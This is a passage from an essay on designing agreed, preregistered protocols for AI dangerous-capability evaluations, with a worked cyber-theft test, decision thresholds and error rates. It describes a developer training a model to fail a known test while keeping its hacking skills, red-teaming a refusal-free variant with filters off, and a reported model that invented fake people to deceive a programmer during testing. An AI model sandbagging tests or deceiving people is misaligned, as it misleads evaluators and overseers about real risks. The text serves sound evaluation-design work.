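AI evaluators often leave out basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one setting that others would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

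A protocol should begin with a claim that a result could contradict, such as "this group would succeed in fewer than 2% of attempts", rather than "the model is safe", which no test can refute. The two sides also need to say which deployment they mean, including who will have access and for how long. They then list the variants they will test and which safeguards are on in each. Paskov and colleagues report that interviewees proposed fixed, versioned snapshots of models. These would let an evaluator confirm that it had received the right version.

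The entries on the actor and budget limit the skill, money and time that testers may use. The entry on the environment describes the network, its defenders and its connection to the outside world. The scoring rules should cover every intercurrent event that either side can foresee, including refusals, crashes and attempts to cheat.

A decision rule assigns an action to each possible result, including inconclusive ones. Its threshold will be partly a value judgement. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, an adversarial collaboration on campus censorship, one side preregistered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions, a figure the paper calls "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". An arbitrary threshold still helps if the parties agree on it before the test, because neither can then move it to suit the result.

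The parties must also decide what error rates they will accept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 5%. This stricter level reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss. For a safety decision, the parties would do better to set separate limits on the chance of clearing a dangerous model and the chance of flagging a safe one.

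Next, each side names the test conditions it would object to if the result went against it, and the testers plan comparison runs that change those conditions. A party that could have raised an objection before the test but did not has a weaker case for raising it later.

Plans also need rules for amendments. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, researchers in drug trials have to amend the protocol if they change the estimand, and they report the number and timing of each intercurrent event. An AI protocol can set the same rules and list the changes to a model or its surroundings that would require a new test. An adjudicator trusted by both sides can decide whether a change or a departure from the protocol is serious, but should not be able to change the threshold. The parties can also agree on who publishes the results, when, and what the developer may remove.

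### A worked agreement

Suppose the institute and the developer in the office example fill in a protocol as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A criminal group that gets past the safeguards will steal the file in fewer than 2% of attempts |
| Deployment | The public product, for 12 months after launch |
| Variant and safeguards | A version of the launch model trained not to refuse, with filters off; a harmless repair task checks that it is as skilled as the launch model |
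| Actor and budget | Two competent programmers prepare for two weeks on 50 practice networks, then use 200 million tokens per attempt |
| Environment | 600 sealed office networks that software generates from an agreed recipe, with one attempt on each; monitoring software cuts off a machine 15 minutes after an alert |
| Scoring | Success means that the file leaves the network; testers rephrase once after a refusal, and rerun attempts that crash or cheat |
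| Decision rule | 6 or fewer successes: the claim stands. 19 or more: the developer must pass a separate test of its safeguards before launch. 7 to 18: the same, unless one repeat on 600 new networks gives 4 or fewer |
| Comparison runs | Defences that respond in 5 minutes, at the developer's request; a scaffold from a second team, at the institute's request |
| Deviations | Both sides approve changes in writing, and the institute reports all of them |
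| Retesting | After 12 months, or sooner if the developer trains the model further or adds tools, or if token prices fall by more than three quarters |
| Adjudicator | A security researcher whom both sides choose and pay equally |
| Publication | The institute publishes within 30 days, whatever the result; the developer may remove only working attack methods and customer data, and the adjudicator checks what it removes |

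The developer and the institute expect the cost of an attempt to fall from $40 to $10 within a year. At that price, a group with $3,000 could make 300 attempts, and a 2% success rate would give it six stolen files. The two sides agreed that more than six would be unacceptable, a limit they had to set by judgment because it couldn't be calculated.

The cut-offs are based on the 2% threshold. If the true success rate were exactly 2%, the model would have a 4.4% chance of getting 6 or fewer successes in 600 attempts, and a 3.6% chance of getting 19 or more. Allowing a repeat with the same cut-off of 6 would raise the chance of wrongly clearing the model to 8.5%. Lowering the cut-off to 4 for the repeat keeps that chance at about 5%. This caution puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a model with a true rate of 1%, half the threshold, would pass the first round only about 60% of the time.

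The model succeeds too rarely here for the testers to compare conditions by their success rates. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate would take more than 1,100 attempts under each condition, so they instead compare how many stages of the attack the model completes.

If the model succeeds three times, the true rate is probably below 1.3%, so the claim stands. The institute can't object that the defences were too quick or that 2% was too generous, because it accepted both. But if the second team's scaffold took the model much further into the networks, the institute can fairly argue that a better scaffold would have produced more thefts. It can also point out that the model might help an intelligence agency, or might get the file by deceiving an accountant, but the protocol doesn't cover either possibility.

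If the model succeeds twenty-seven times, the true rate is probably above 3%, so the claim fails. The developer can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the filters were off, since the claim was about a group that had already got past them. It can still argue that its safeguards will keep such groups out, but it now has to show this in a separate test. If the model made much less progress against the five-minute defences, the developer can also argue that well-defended companies face less danger. That argument would not apply to small firms whose defences respond as slowly as those in the main test.

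If there are eleven successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so neither side can claim it was right. Under the agreed rule, the developer must either test its safeguards or pay for the repeat test. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on the developer, but it accepted the rule when it could still have asked for more attempts.

The agreement limits only the objections of those who signed it. An outside researcher can still object that a 15-minute response is unrealistically fast for a small firm. Because the protocol is public, the researcher can also identify the disputed entry and propose a run to test it.

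### Easy tests and leaked tests

A developer controls access to its model, so it can refuse to sign until the institute accepts a small budget or a crude scaffold. Tests can also become weaker when both sides act in good faith. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from another adversarial collaboration, explains that when collaborators look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction, they may compromise on ones that test only peripheral matters. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* adds that one side cannot drive an adversarial collaboration alone.

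The FDA bargains from a much stronger position than AI evaluators do, because a company needs its approval to sell a drug. A third party could give AI evaluators similar support by setting minimum conditions for a public claim of low risk, such as a budget and number of attempts. These would rule out the worst bargains. But developers might never offer more than the minimums, which would become too low as tokens got cheaper. Someone would also have to enforce them, which bodies that set voluntary standards cannot do.

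Evaluators without that power can still copy the FDA's letter of non-agreement, which may list the points the two sides did settle. If the institute thinks the developer's budget is too small, it can publish that disagreement before the test, so readers know it objected before it saw the result.

Developers can also train for a test they know. A developer that wants to launch its model would prefer a low score for dangerous skills. It could train the model to fail on networks built from the agreed recipe and leave its hacking skills otherwise intact.

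Withholding part of the test makes this harder. In the worked agreement, the adjudicator could wait until the developer had finalized the model before generating the 600 networks, and could add 100 more built from a recipe the developer had never seen. If the model did much better on the unfamiliar networks, everyone would have reason to distrust its low score on the other 600.

This check would miss training that also lowered the model's score on the unfamiliar networks. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record everything, so the institute can use each hidden set only once. The developer also cannot inspect the hidden networks before it signs, so it has to trust the adjudicator to make them a fair test of the claim. If the developer loses, it will probably dispute their fairness first.

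Ferrante and colleagues also held back data to avoid fitting their methods to the data used for the final test. For two of their three kinds of brain recording, analysts refined their methods on a third of the participants and then applied the finished methods to the rest. The 50 practice networks likewise let the programmers improve their scaffold without fitting it to the networks used in the test.

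### Fast releases and surprises

Negotiation takes time. The FDA allows itself 45 days to review a single protocol, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that each adversarial collaboration in that field takes years and costs a great deal. A developer may release several models before its lawyers finish negotiating the terms for testing the first.

The institute and the developer can avoid much of this delay by negotiating a template once and changing only the variant, budget and date for each new model. Expiry dates stop people from relying on old results for too long. But a 12-month period is largely a guess, and someone could publish a much better scaffold in the second month. The triggers for early retesting help only if somebody notices them, and the developer will often know first. Expiry also cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

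Behaviours that nobody anticipated are the hardest to agree on before a test. A protocol about stealing a file would not have set a threshold for inventing fake people to deceive a programmer, which Mythos 5 did during AISI's test in July 2026. Registered reports suggest a partial solution, since researchers can add unplanned analyses without presenting them as tests of the original hypothesis. AISI could likewise report a dangerous surprise immediately but leave it out of the planned score. To estimate how often the behaviour happens, the evaluator and developer would need a new protocol and new runs.

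This separation may lead readers to take "unplanned" to mean "unimportant". A developer could truthfully announce that its model had passed every agreed threshold, even if the most worrying finding was in an appendix. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that any serious unplanned harm, such as an attack on a real system, suspends the launch until the adjudicator has heard both sides. That clause would resemble the FDA's power to reopen an agreement over a substantial scientific issue, and would be open to the same complaint that Valentine and Varond made. If the clause is broad enough to cover surprises, either side can try to use it to escape a result it dislikes.
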